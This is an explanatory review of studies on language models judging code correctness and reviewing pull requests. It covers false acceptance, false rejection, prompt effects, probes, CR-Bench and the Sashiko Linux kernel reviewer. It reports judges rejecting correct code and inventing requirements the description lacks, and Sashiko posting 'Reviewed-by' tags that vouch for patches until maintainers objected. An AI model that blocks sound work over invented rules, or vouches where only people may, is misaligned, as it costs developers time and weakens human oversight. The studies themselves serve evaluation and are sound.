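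A judge that can already find the input that exposes a bug still needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure, such as rejecting any program whose output differs from the required output.

### Familiar solutions

The available evidence suggests that disguising code makes its faults harder for models to find. This counts against the explanation that judges overlook faults because the code looks like a known solution, since disguising the code should then help them. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to locate a fault in a Java or Python program, then locate the same fault after researchers had changed the program without changing its behaviour. Almost all the models did noticeably worse the second time. Claude models did best overall, and most models had more trouble with Java than with Python.

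Part of this drop may be due to chance, as in Crupi and colleagues' test of harmless rewrites. The second test used only faults that the model had already located, so the model's score could only stay the same or fall. The task is easier than judging in one respect, because the model does not have to determine whether the program has a fault.

Familiarity with code seems to make faults easier to find more often than it hides them. In Moon and colleagues' study, disguising programs with random variable names also lowered most judges' catch rates. But a disguise can make code harder to read as well as less familiar, so these experiments can't rule out that familiarity hides some faults. In some programs, the added difficulty of reading could outweigh the benefit of making the code less familiar.

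Results on HumanEval, a set of well-known problems, also cast doubt on the idea that familiarity often hides faults. Three closed models in Jin and Chen's tests accepted few of the faulty versions. However, the problems are easy, and a judge that has memorized the exact solution may detect a changed symbol more easily than one that has learned it only roughly.

### Signals inside the model

A judge might also have information about a fault without that information affecting its verdict. As a language model processes a program, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) studies whether these numbers separate correct programs from faulty ones in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

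Their most successful method is simple. It averages the hidden states for a set of correct programs and for a set of faulty ones, and subtracts the second average from the first:

*v* = average for correct programs − average for faulty programs

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new program with hidden state *h* gets the score

*h* · *v* / |*v*|

which measures how far *h* lies in that direction. A higher score should mean that the program is more likely to be correct.

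One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A model wrote a tidy loop that went through the odd positions instead. In an earlier study, a score of this kind ranked the correct program above the faulty one, but the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to each program's text did not. The model therefore had some information about the fault that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

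Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such a score tracks the fault or incidental differences in style. They made mutants of the reference solutions to HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and kept those that failed the tests. A larger model then rewrote many of the mutants, for instance by renaming variables, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant.

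| Faulty programs used to find the direction | Unseen mutant pairs separated, BigCodeBench | Correct program chosen from four, BigCodeBench | Correct program chosen from four, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own failed attempts | not tested | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Mutants and rewritten mutants | 81.7% | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Guessing | – | 25% | 25% |

Adding the rewrites hardly changed how well the score separated mutants from reference solutions, so Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't seem to depend on surface features such as names. This evidence is limited because they rewrote only the mutants. The score could separate a rewritten mutant from its reference solution partly based on the larger model's style. They also included the rewrites among the programs used to find the direction. A stricter test would be to find the direction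 using unrewritten pairs and then apply it to pairs in which both programs had been rewritten.

The last two columns show more revealing tests, in which the wrong candidates were complete attempts by a model rather than altered copies of the reference solution. On BigCodeBench, a direction based on mutants did worse than guessing, partly because the researchers had to choose which of the model's layers to read, and the best layer for mutants wasn't the best for complete attempts. Choosing the layer with BigCodeBench programs raised the score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On HumanEval, the loss was only about 5 points.

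These results give some reason to doubt that models simply recognise published solutions. If the direction had measured familiarity with the reference solution, it should also have picked that solution from the four candidates, but on BigCodeBench it mostly failed to. For these small models, then, distinguishing a solution from a damaged copy is partly a different skill from distinguishing it from a coherent wrong attempt. Mahmud's chip-design results showed a similar difference in the verdicts of much stronger models.

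A score that separates programs doesn't prove that the model uses the same information when it gives a verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also applies to the probe in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study of security flaws.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

On this evidence, judges accept plausible faulty code mainly because they don't consider an input that exposes the fault, or they make a mistake when tracing the code on that input. In a substantial minority of misses, the judge finds the fault but excuses it. Comments make acceptance more likely, but judges also accept many faulty programs that have none. There is little evidence that familiar solutions play a large part, although no study here has tested that well.

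A better test of familiarity would change the description instead of the code. In the exam-score example, one description could ask for scores of at least the pass mark, and the other for scores above it:

| | "at least mark" | "more than mark" |
|---|---|---|
| `s >= mark` | correct | faulty |
| `s > mark` | faulty | correct |

A tester could pair two programs, one using `>=` and the other `>`, with two descriptions, so that each program is correct under one description and faulty under the other. A judge that always accepts `>=` because it looks familiar and rejects `>` because it doesn't would catch 50% of the faulty cases and reject 50% of the correct ones, giving a J (catch rate minus false-rejection rate) of zero. The tester could also show each pairing with the usual variable names and with neutral ones, and with and without a comment calling the code correct, to measure the effects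 of names, comments and familiarity on the same programs.

To find out why a judge accepted a faulty program, the tester could then ask three more questions in separate conversations. For the `>` mutant under the first description, these would be:

1. What does the function return for the scores [50] and a pass mark of 50?
2. What should it return according to the description?
3. Given these scores and this pass mark, is the program correct?

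If the judge answers the first two questions correctly and now rejects the program, it probably hadn't considered that input before. If it still accepts the program, it is treating the fault as acceptable. A wrong answer to the first question suggests that the judge traced the code incorrectly, and a wrong answer to the second suggests that it misunderstood the task.

The tester would also have to ask about harmless inputs and the correct programs, because asking about any particular case may make a judge more likely to report a bug.

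## Rejection of correct but unusual code

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a program that works. The compact version of the exam-score function is at risk of this, because it is correct but doesn't look like the usual solution:

```python
def pass_share(scores, mark):
    return sum(s >= mark for s in scores) / max(len(scores), 1)
```

Suppose a judge calls this function faulty. Here are three imaginary explanations, each with a different cause:

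- "The function crashes on an empty list because it never checks for one." The usual solution has a visible check, so the judge assumes that code without one can't handle the case. This is a reaction to unfamiliar form. The claim is false, since the function returns 0.0.
- "The function accepts scores below 0 or above 100." This is true, but the description sets no such limits. The judge has invented a requirement.
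- "The logic for calculating the fraction is incorrect." The judge names no line and no input that gives a wrong result. This suggests a general readiness to say "wrong".

A judge's stated reason can have nothing to do with its verdict, so it is only weak evidence of the cause. A better test is to show the judge the original function as well. If the judge rejects the unusual version because its form is unfamiliar, it should accept the original, which has the usual loop and check. If it rejects code that doesn't limit the scores, it should reject both versions, because neither does. A judge with a general bias toward answering "wrong" will also reject many ordinary programs, and its rejection rate may change a lot with the wording of the question.

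### Judges reject standard solutions too

The correct programs in Jin and Chen's paired tests are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so unfamiliar form is unlikely to explain most of the rejections. Five models judged every program with three prompts:

- The bare prompt asks only for Yes or No.
- The explanation prompt asks for Yes or No, followed by a short explanation.
- The repair prompt asks for Yes or No and then, if the answer is No, for an explanation and corrected code.

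The table shows the results for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

| Judge and prompt | False rejection, HumanEval | False acceptance, HumanEval | J (points) | False rejection, MBPP | False acceptance, MBPP | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare | 26.2% | 2.4% | 71.4 | 35.9% | 3.7% | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o, explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5 | 74.1% | 0% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o, repair | 73.2% | 0% | 26.8 | 87.9% | about 0% | about 12 |
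| Claude Sonnet 4.5, bare | 26.2% | 2.4% | 71.4 | 58.5% | 6.6% | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 64.7 | 55.7% | 6.9% | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, repair | 36.0% | 0.6% | 63.4 | 62.3% | 5.4% | 32.3 |

Jin and Chen describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but for GPT-4o the repair prompt added far more errors than it removed. With the bare prompt, the model accepted only 4 of the 164 faulty HumanEval programs. With the repair prompt, it rejected all 164, but it also rejected 77 more correct programs than before, bringing the total to 73% of the correct programs.

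The size of the effect depends on the model. On HumanEval, the repair prompt raised the false-rejection rate of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) from 57% to 84% and that of Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) from 36% to 49%. The evidence for the other two models is weaker because Jin and Chen got different results when they reran the repair prompt for a later experiment. Claude's rate was 36% in one run and 46% in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) had rates of 34% and 25%, compared with 26% for the bare prompt, so the repair prompt may have had no real effect on it.

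Models from 2026 still differ widely in how readily they reject correct code, even when given the same question, as in Mahmud's chip-design tests.

### Why asking for a repair leads to more rejections

The prompts ask for the verdict first, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so GPT-4o wrote "No" before it wrote any explanation or repair. Writing the explanation therefore can't have led it to find faults, and the request alone must have changed the verdict.

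The wording of the repair prompt may be part of the reason. It includes instructions for a No answer but none for Yes, which could suggest that No is expected. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their longer prompts may have encouraged the models to apply other standards, such as good programming practice.

The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported the verdict before it. They found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and in 93% of these the model rejected the program and then explained why the code was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of these it accepted the program and then described a defect. A model that gives a verdict before working through the code may well reach a different conclusion afterwards.

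In an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested two prompts that have the model analyse the code before judging it, without asking for a repair. The "obligations" prompt has the model list everything the description requires, check the code against each item and then decide. The "comparison" prompt has it summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two.

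| GPT-4o, false-rejection rate in the 2025 study | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 47.6% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| Repair prompt | 89.0% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Obligations prompt | 28.0% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Comparison prompt | 14.6% | 31.1% | 10.0% |

The comparison prompt lowered GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on all three sets, but it raised Gemini's rate on MBPP from 33.5% to 37.5%. The obligations prompt raised GPT-4o's rate on MBPP. The study included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether GPT-4o became better at recognising correct code or accepted more programs of every kind. The new prompts also moved the verdict to the end and dropped the repair at the same time.

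With the bare prompt, GPT-4o's results also differed between the two studies, with 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs rejected in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026. One possible reason is a difference in the input code. For the 2026 study, Jin and Chen assembled complete functions from the parts in the dataset, a step that the earlier paper doesn't describe.

Newer models show a related tendency to change more than necessary when they repair code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave five leading models programs that were almost correct. GPT-5.5 (2026) then classified 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than needed. Many replaced the program's method, added defensive checks or changed the form of the output. The paper says the models behaved "as if asked to deliver robust code", and telling them to preserve the original helped. Asking a judge with the same tendency for a repair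 could make it treat extra checks as part of the requirement. The 530 repairs don't show how common the tendency is, because the researchers selected them for their large changes.

### What the judges claimed was wrong

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of correct programs by the main reason the judge gave. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the original exam-score function.

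| Claimed fault | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 48.2% | "The fraction is calculated incorrectly." |
| Breaks a requirement that isn't in the description | 14.1% | "Scores above 100 should cause an error." |
| Wrong at a boundary | 13.2% | "A score equal to the mark doesn't count as a pass." |
| Does something other than the description, which the judge has misread | 11.7% | "It should return the number of passes." |
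| Anything else | 12.8% | "The loop is too slow." |

Claims of wrong logic were the most common for all five models. The models often made these claims without giving an input that would show the program failing, which fits a general readiness to say "wrong". Invented requirements were a smaller but substantial group. Some of the remaining 12.8% also belong in that group, such as complaints about speed when the description doesn't mention it.

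Boundary claims made up a larger share for GPT-4o than for the models overall. Jin and Chen suggest that the judges report common mistakes whether or not the program contains them. Off-by-one errors are common in real code, so a judge may report one wherever `>=` appears.

Judges rarely complained explicitly about style, but this doesn't rule out unfamiliar form as a cause of rejections. The list of categories had none for unusual methods, and a judge that couldn't follow one might call the logic wrong. Crupi and colleagues found some rejections of this kind, where judges objected to code because it used parts of the standard Java library that they couldn't see.

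A judge can correctly reject a faulty program but misidentify the bug. Jin and Chen checked the explanations judges gave when they correctly rejected faulty programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o described the right consequence, such as a wrong output, 98% of the time, but the right type of bug only 59% of the time. The consequence is easy to get right because most bugs cause a wrong output.

The second figure probably understates how well GPT-4o did. In one of the paper's examples, a function that counts digits has a loop that stops when `n` reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge pointed to that condition and explained that the loop should continue until `n` is 0. The check still counted this as a mistake because the judge classified the bug as "missing logic", while its label in the dataset was "wrong value".

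### Whether the descriptions or the reference solutions are to blame

Judging by the reported rates, about three quarters of the false rejections that came with an explanation were on MBPP. Its descriptions are usually a single sentence, and some are unclear. For example, "find the share of students who passed" doesn't specify whether a score equal to the pass mark is a pass, so a judge could reasonably reject code that uses `>=`.

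*MHPP* (2024) attributes 10.59% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions, and another 8.23% to missing constraints or wrong tests. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how many tasks have such flaws. The hand-checked subset of MBPP has only 427 problems, according to *ClarifyGPT* (2023). Jin and Chen's counts imply that GPT-4o judged 513 problems, so at least 86 of them, or about one in six, must have come from outside that subset.

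Unclear descriptions probably explain some of the rejections on MBPP. With the bare prompt, Claude rejected correct programs more than twice as often on MBPP as on HumanEval. But GPT-4o's rejection rate was only about 10 points higher on MBPP, and Gemini's only 9.

Unclear task descriptions can't be the main cause of every false rejection. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) notes that HumanEval's descriptions include the function's header and several example outputs, yet the closed models still rejected about a quarter of its correct solutions with the bare prompt. GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on MBPP also rose from 36% to 88% when only the prompt changed. Unclear descriptions may give a strict judge more to object to, but they don't explain that increase, because the descriptions stayed the same.

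Some reference solutions may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found errors in a few of HumanEval's solutions, and a judge is right to reject those. With the bare prompt, GPT-4o and Claude each rejected 43 of the 164 HumanEval solutions and Gemini rejected 42. Jin and Chen report only these totals, not how many of the same programs all three judges rejected. If the judges mostly rejected the same programs, the solutions or their descriptions would deserve a closer look; otherwise, the judges would be the more likely cause.

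### What happens when only the form changes

Results from studies of harmless code changes seem to conflict on whether judges tend to reject unfamiliar code. GPT-4-turbo rejected some harmless rewrites of programs it had accepted, although its inconsistency may explain some of these rejections. Yet in Moon and colleagues' tests, random variable names moved the judges towards acceptance in 80% of cases.

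Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is a clear example of the second pattern. With random names, its acceptance rate for correct Python programs rose from 64% to 73%, but its catch rate fell from 81% to 69%. Its J fell slightly, from 45 to 42 points. The random names made it more likely to accept both correct and buggy programs, whereas a bias against unfamiliar code would have made it less likely to accept them.

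Very short names can have the opposite effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter when Moon and colleagues gave every variable a one-letter name.

These results can all be true, because each study changed something different. Crupi and colleagues also report one combined rate for all their kinds of rewrite, only one of which involved renaming. Code can be unfamiliar in many ways, and judges don't seem to react to all of them the same way.

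None of these changes gives the program a different method. This version of the exam-score function does:

```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def pass_share(scores, mark):
    ordered = sorted(scores)
    failed = bisect_left(ordered, mark)
    return (len(ordered) - failed) / max(len(ordered), 1)
```

The unusual version sorts the scores, counts those below the pass mark and subtracts that count from the total. Replacing `bisect_left` with `bisect_right` would create the same bug as changing `>=` to `>` in the original, because a score equal to the mark would count as a fail. A tester could compare a judge's J on this pair with its J on the usual pair. If the judge rejected both unusual programs, it would be reacting to the method without detecting the bug.

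The nearest evidence on how judges treat unusual methods comes from mathematics. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a language model's grades for students' proofs with those of human graders. The model sometimes gave a proof a lower grade because its approach was very different from the instructor's solution. It also lowered grades when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip. A code judge usually has no official solution, but it may write or recall one, as the prompt in CodeJudgeBench encourages, and then penalize correct code for differing from it.

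Programming contests would be a good source of correct but unusual programs, because many problems have several correct methods. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) describes a grading scheme that labels each correct algorithm by whether it matches the official one. A tester could use these labels to check whether judges reject the algorithms that differ more often than those that match.

### Why unusual code deserves some suspicion

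Distrusting unusual code isn't entirely unreasonable. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects and found that lines with bugs were less predictable than other lines. They used a simple language model that estimates how likely each token (a name, number or symbol) is from the tokens around it. For a line with *N* tokens, they calculated

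*H* = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log₂(probability of each token)

A higher *H* means a more surprising line. An increase of one bit means that the tokens are, on average, half as probable.

| Size of the bug fix | Extra surprise of buggy lines | Fall in surprise after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 lines removed | 1.67 to 1.80 bits | 1.52 to 1.62 bits |
| Up to 30 lines removed | 0.80 to 0.84 bits | 0.53 to 0.58 bits |

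The difference was largest for small fixes, which most resemble the bugs planted in this field's studies. Larger fixes probably also replace ordinary lines that weren't part of the bug.

In one case, a line in Facebook's software for Android set a variable to `null` when it should have created an empty token object. The faulty line had a surprise score of 6.07 bits, and the corrected line, which followed a pattern used elsewhere in the file, scored 1.95. But the score can mislead. When a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`, the faulty line was unsurprising because it already existed elsewhere. Correcting it raised its score by 5.75 bits. In another case, a new logging statement was surprising but correct.

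Surprise is therefore a real but weak cue that a line contains a bug. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by surprise alone and inspected the top 5%, they did only 17% better than random inspection. Some kinds of line, such as declarations with new names, are always surprising. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for the kind of line and how often that kind had contained bugs, it did more than twice as well as random inspection.

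How useful surprise is to a judge as a sign of a bug also depends on how common bugs are. In Ray and colleagues' data, only about 0.15% of lines were buggy. Suppose the surprise scores of buggy and other lines follow bell curves of the same width, separated by as much as in the small fixes. About 14% of buggy lines would score as high as the most surprising 5% of other lines, so a surprising line would be about 2.8 times as likely as average to have a bug. Even so, more than 99% of the surprising lines would be correct.

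Surprising code looks like a much more useful sign of a bug in a benchmark where half the programs are faulty. If this sign worked equally well for whole programs, about 74% of the surprising programs in such a benchmark would be faulty. A judge that learned from that benchmark to distrust unusual code would reject far too much correct code in ordinary use.

### Running the judge's own repair

Jin and Chen use a filter to catch false rejections. When a judge rejects a program and supplies corrected code, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, then uses the results to decide whether the rejection stands.

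| Original program | Judge's repair | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Accepts the program |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again, up to twice |

The filter greatly reduced false rejections for every model. These are the results on HumanEval with the repair prompt:

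| Judge | False rejection before | False rejection after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

Claude's J rose from 52 to 88 points and GPT-4o's from 29 to 75. On MBPP, the average false-rejection rate of the five models fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. Gemini's lower false-acceptance rate on HumanEval probably reflects variation between runs, because the filter only turns rejections into acceptances and so can't lower that rate.

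These gains depend on having good tests. A reference solution should pass its own benchmark's tests, so running those tests without a judge would have accepted nearly all the correct programs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the filter still rejected 23% of the correct programs. Some of the extra tests may have expected the wrong output, and the filter couldn't help when a judge supplied no usable repair. The experiment shows that running code can correct a judge's verdicts, but the judge is of little use when good tests already exist.

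Part of the idea could still work without trusted tests, because comparing the outputs of the original and the repair requires only inputs, not expected results. If a judge flags the compact exam-score function as unable to handle an empty list, its repair might add `if not scores: return 0.0`. Both versions would agree on every input, so the repair would be unnecessary. If the repair instead raises an error for scores above 100, the versions would differ on the list `[105]`. A person could then check the description, which sets no upper limit.

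The same comparison could help show whether an unclear task description caused a rejection. If the judge interpreted the task differently, its repair should behave differently, so identical behaviour suggests that ambiguity wasn't the reason. Jin and Chen don't report how many of the rejections they reversed had a repair that behaved identically and how many had one that failed the tests.

Without trusted tests, though, the comparison could also lead to accepting a buggy program. A judge might correctly reject the `>` mutant but blame the wrong line, and its repair might only rewrite the loop and keep the `>`. The two versions would then produce the same output on every input, and a filter that accepted the program because they matched would wrongly override the judge's rejection.

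## What code review in use shows

Most of the tests so far gave the judge a complete program and a description of what it should do. At work, programmers more often want a review of a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a larger codebase. The reviewer reads the changes and comments on them, and the programmer decides what to do about each comment.

Some bugs aren't visible in the changed lines, so a judge that sees only the diff can't find them. Suppose a programmer makes `pass_share` return a percentage instead of a fraction and updates its description to match. For the scores 40, 50 and 60 and a pass mark of 50, the function now returns about 66.7, as described. But code in an unchanged file still multiplies the result by 100 before printing it, so the school's report shows that 6,667% of students passed.

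A pull request also lacks a full specification. It usually comes with a few sentences about its purpose, and nothing lists what the rest of the project expects from the code. Most changes are sound, whereas in many of the earlier benchmarks at least half the programs were faulty.

### When most changes are sound

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a judge catches 90% of those but falsely rejects 30% of the sound ones.

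| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound changes | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| All | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 alarms (13.6%) are correct, even though the judge's J is 60 points. For half the alarms in this project to be correct, the false-rejection rate would have to fall from 30% to 4.7%, far below the rate many judges achieve on single functions.

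Whether such a reviewer is worth having depends on what its alarms cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its own reviewer. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check a reviewer's comment, a false alarm wastes another 10, and a real catch saves an hour. If 13.6% of the comments are right, each comment wastes about 5.5 minutes on average. The reviewer would break even if about 21% were right. If a real catch saves a whole working day instead, the reviewer saves about 50 minutes per comment even at 13.6%.

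A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms and removed 90% of the false ones, about 69 alarms would remain, 59% of them correct, and the catch rate would fall from 90% to 81%. This assumes the second check doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful when the same model does both.

### CR-Bench

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested reviewers on pull requests that had introduced real bugs. They started from the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from, and worked backwards:

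1. Take the lines that a fix removed, and use the project's history to find the pull request that added them.
2. Discard the bug if the lines came from more than one pull request.
3. Ask a language model whether a careful reviewer could have prevented the bug, and discard it if not.
4. Turn the original bug report into a description of what the reviewer should have found.

This produced 584 pull requests. The researchers checked 174 of them by hand and used those to test GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini (both 2025). Each model reviewed the diff once. In a second set-up, it was also told to check its own review for missed bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) sorted every comment into three groups: those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of comments in the first two groups divided by the number in the third.

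The last column of the table is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found (recall) | Comments about the known bug (precision) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 5.11 | about 220 |
| GPT-5.2, told to find more | 32.8% | 5.1% | 1.95 | about 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 2.89 | about 230 |
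| GPT-5-mini, told to find more | 27.6% | 3.2% | 0.91 | about 790 |

When pressed to find more, GPT-5.2 caught 10 more of the 174 bugs but also made about 160 more noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5-mini caught 16 more bugs and made about 35 more noise comments for each. GPT-5.2's gain of 10 bugs is small enough to be due to chance, but its rise in noise isn't. It wrote fewer comments in total when pressed, about 1,120 instead of 1,320, so noise replaced valid suggestions.

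The precision figures are very low mainly because the benchmark lists only one bug per pull request, while GPT-5.2 wrote between seven and eight comments on each in its single pass. Even if it had found every bug, its precision would have been only about 13%. The signal-to-noise ratio avoids this problem, but it relies on another model to classify suggestions as valid, and it counts a remark about style the same as a serious bug.

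Recall is the more reliable result, and it is low even though the researchers had removed bugs that a reviewer couldn't reasonably have caught. Both models saw only the diff and the pull request's description. Pereira and colleagues think this is why the models did worse on some kinds of bug, such as functions that didn't do what users needed. Every pull request in the benchmark contains a bug, so it can't show how often a reviewer wrongly flags a sound change. It also leaves out bugs that arise when two separate pull requests clash.

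### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko reviews patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Google engineer Roman Gushchin built it with colleagues, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation. Its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages. In each of the first seven, a model reads the patch with a different concern in mind, such as memory, locking or security. The later stages merge duplicate findings, drop those that fail a check against the code, estimate how serious the rest are and write the report. Sashiko can also read files that the patch didn't change.

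*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months before. Gushchin collected the bugs from "Fixes:" tags, which kernel developers add to a repair to name the earlier patch that caused the problem. He didn't filter the set, so it includes build failures and performance problems that he considers very hard or impossible to find by reading. The announcement doesn't explain how he decided whether Sashiko's review comments matched the later fixes. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, puts Sashiko's catch rate at about 50%.

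The result shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss, since human reviewers had missed every one of these. It doesn't support the documentation's suggestion that Sashiko is therefore "in some sense" already above human level. The set includes only bugs that people missed, so their score is zero by construction, and Sashiko would also score zero on a set of bugs it had missed. Because the result doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch Sashiko would have caught, it couldn't justify replacing human reviewers.

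The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Gushchin calls Sashiko "rarely dead wrong" but says it tends to flag trivial issues. Its documentation gives a false-alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manually checked reviews. Kernel developers disagree widely about the rate. In *Stop false review statements* (May 2026), Kozlowski estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false, and Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of the ones he had seen were true.

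Both developers could be describing the same tool accurately. Suppose it catches 80% of faulty patches and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 2% of the patches in one part of the kernel are faulty, only 14% of its alarms will be right. If 40% are faulty in another part, 84% will be right. Fault rates that far apart seem unlikely, so the two developers probably also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Gushchin adds that only some parts of the kernel have good instructions for the model.

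Stoakes (2026), in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, found Sashiko useful but noisier than an earlier set of review prompts run through Claude, and wanted fewer false alarms before it sent reviews by email. According to Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, the developers of the ext4 file system first had reviews go only to the patch's author and the maintainer, but later asked for them on their public mailing list because the false alarms were tolerable.

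Some of the dispute is about what to count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and that Stoakes objected that this was per review rather than per comment. If every review had two comments and 60% of reviews had at least one correct comment, the share of correct comments could be from 30% to 60%.

The same analysis sorted 466 of Sashiko's findings on memory-management patches by what they were about.

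| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A bug that was there before | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

A program sorted the findings by looking for typical phrases, so the shares are approximate, and they don't show whether the findings were right. A judge that sees only single functions couldn't produce the 12%. The 9% about old bugs are hard to score, because such a comment may be true and valuable, but the patch's author didn't cause the bug and may regard the comment as noise. Comments about old bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up more than a quarter of the text on average.

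Besides wasting time, a convincing false alarm might lead a developer to change working code and add a bug, as another LWN reader, iabervon, argued in reply to Paf. Paf thought the risk was overblown, because they had not yet seen Sashiko report a bug as definite when there was none. The test on 1,000 old bugs can't show whether false alarms lead to new bugs, because nobody acted on the comments.

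Kozlowski's main complaint was that Sashiko had begun to post a "Reviewed-by" tag, which kernel developers use to vouch for a patch, when it found no problems. Several maintainers objected that only a person can vouch for a patch, and Gushchin paused the tags. Reviewers' error rates are another reason for caution. If 5% of patches are faulty and a reviewer catches 53% of those while flagging 20% of the sound ones, 3% of the patches it passes are still faulty.

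### What developers' reactions measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own reviewers on nearly all of their code. Neither has published a catch rate with a matching false-rejection rate for this work. They mostly report how developers respond.

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (both 2025) and accepted a lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the diff. In use, authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 53% for pull requests that people wrote and 46% for those that OpenAI's coding agent wrote on its own.

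Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and then check each other's findings. After Anthropic introduced the reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer reports findings on 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The reviewer isn't allowed to approve pull requests.

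The 52.7% and 1% figures are not comparable because the two measures treat unanswered comments in opposite ways.

| What happens | OpenAI's measure | Anthropic's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The author fixes a real bug | success | success |
| The author ignores a real bug | failure | success |
| The author ignores a false alarm | failure | success |
| The author changes sound code because of a false alarm | success | success |
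| The author marks a false alarm as incorrect | failure | failure |
| The reviewer misses a bug | not counted | not counted |
| The reviewer rightly stays silent | not counted | not counted |

If 15% of Anthropic's findings were wrong and engineers marked only one in twenty of those, the published figure would still be under 1%. OpenAI's measure probably understates how many findings are correct, since code authors may leave a real but minor problem for later.

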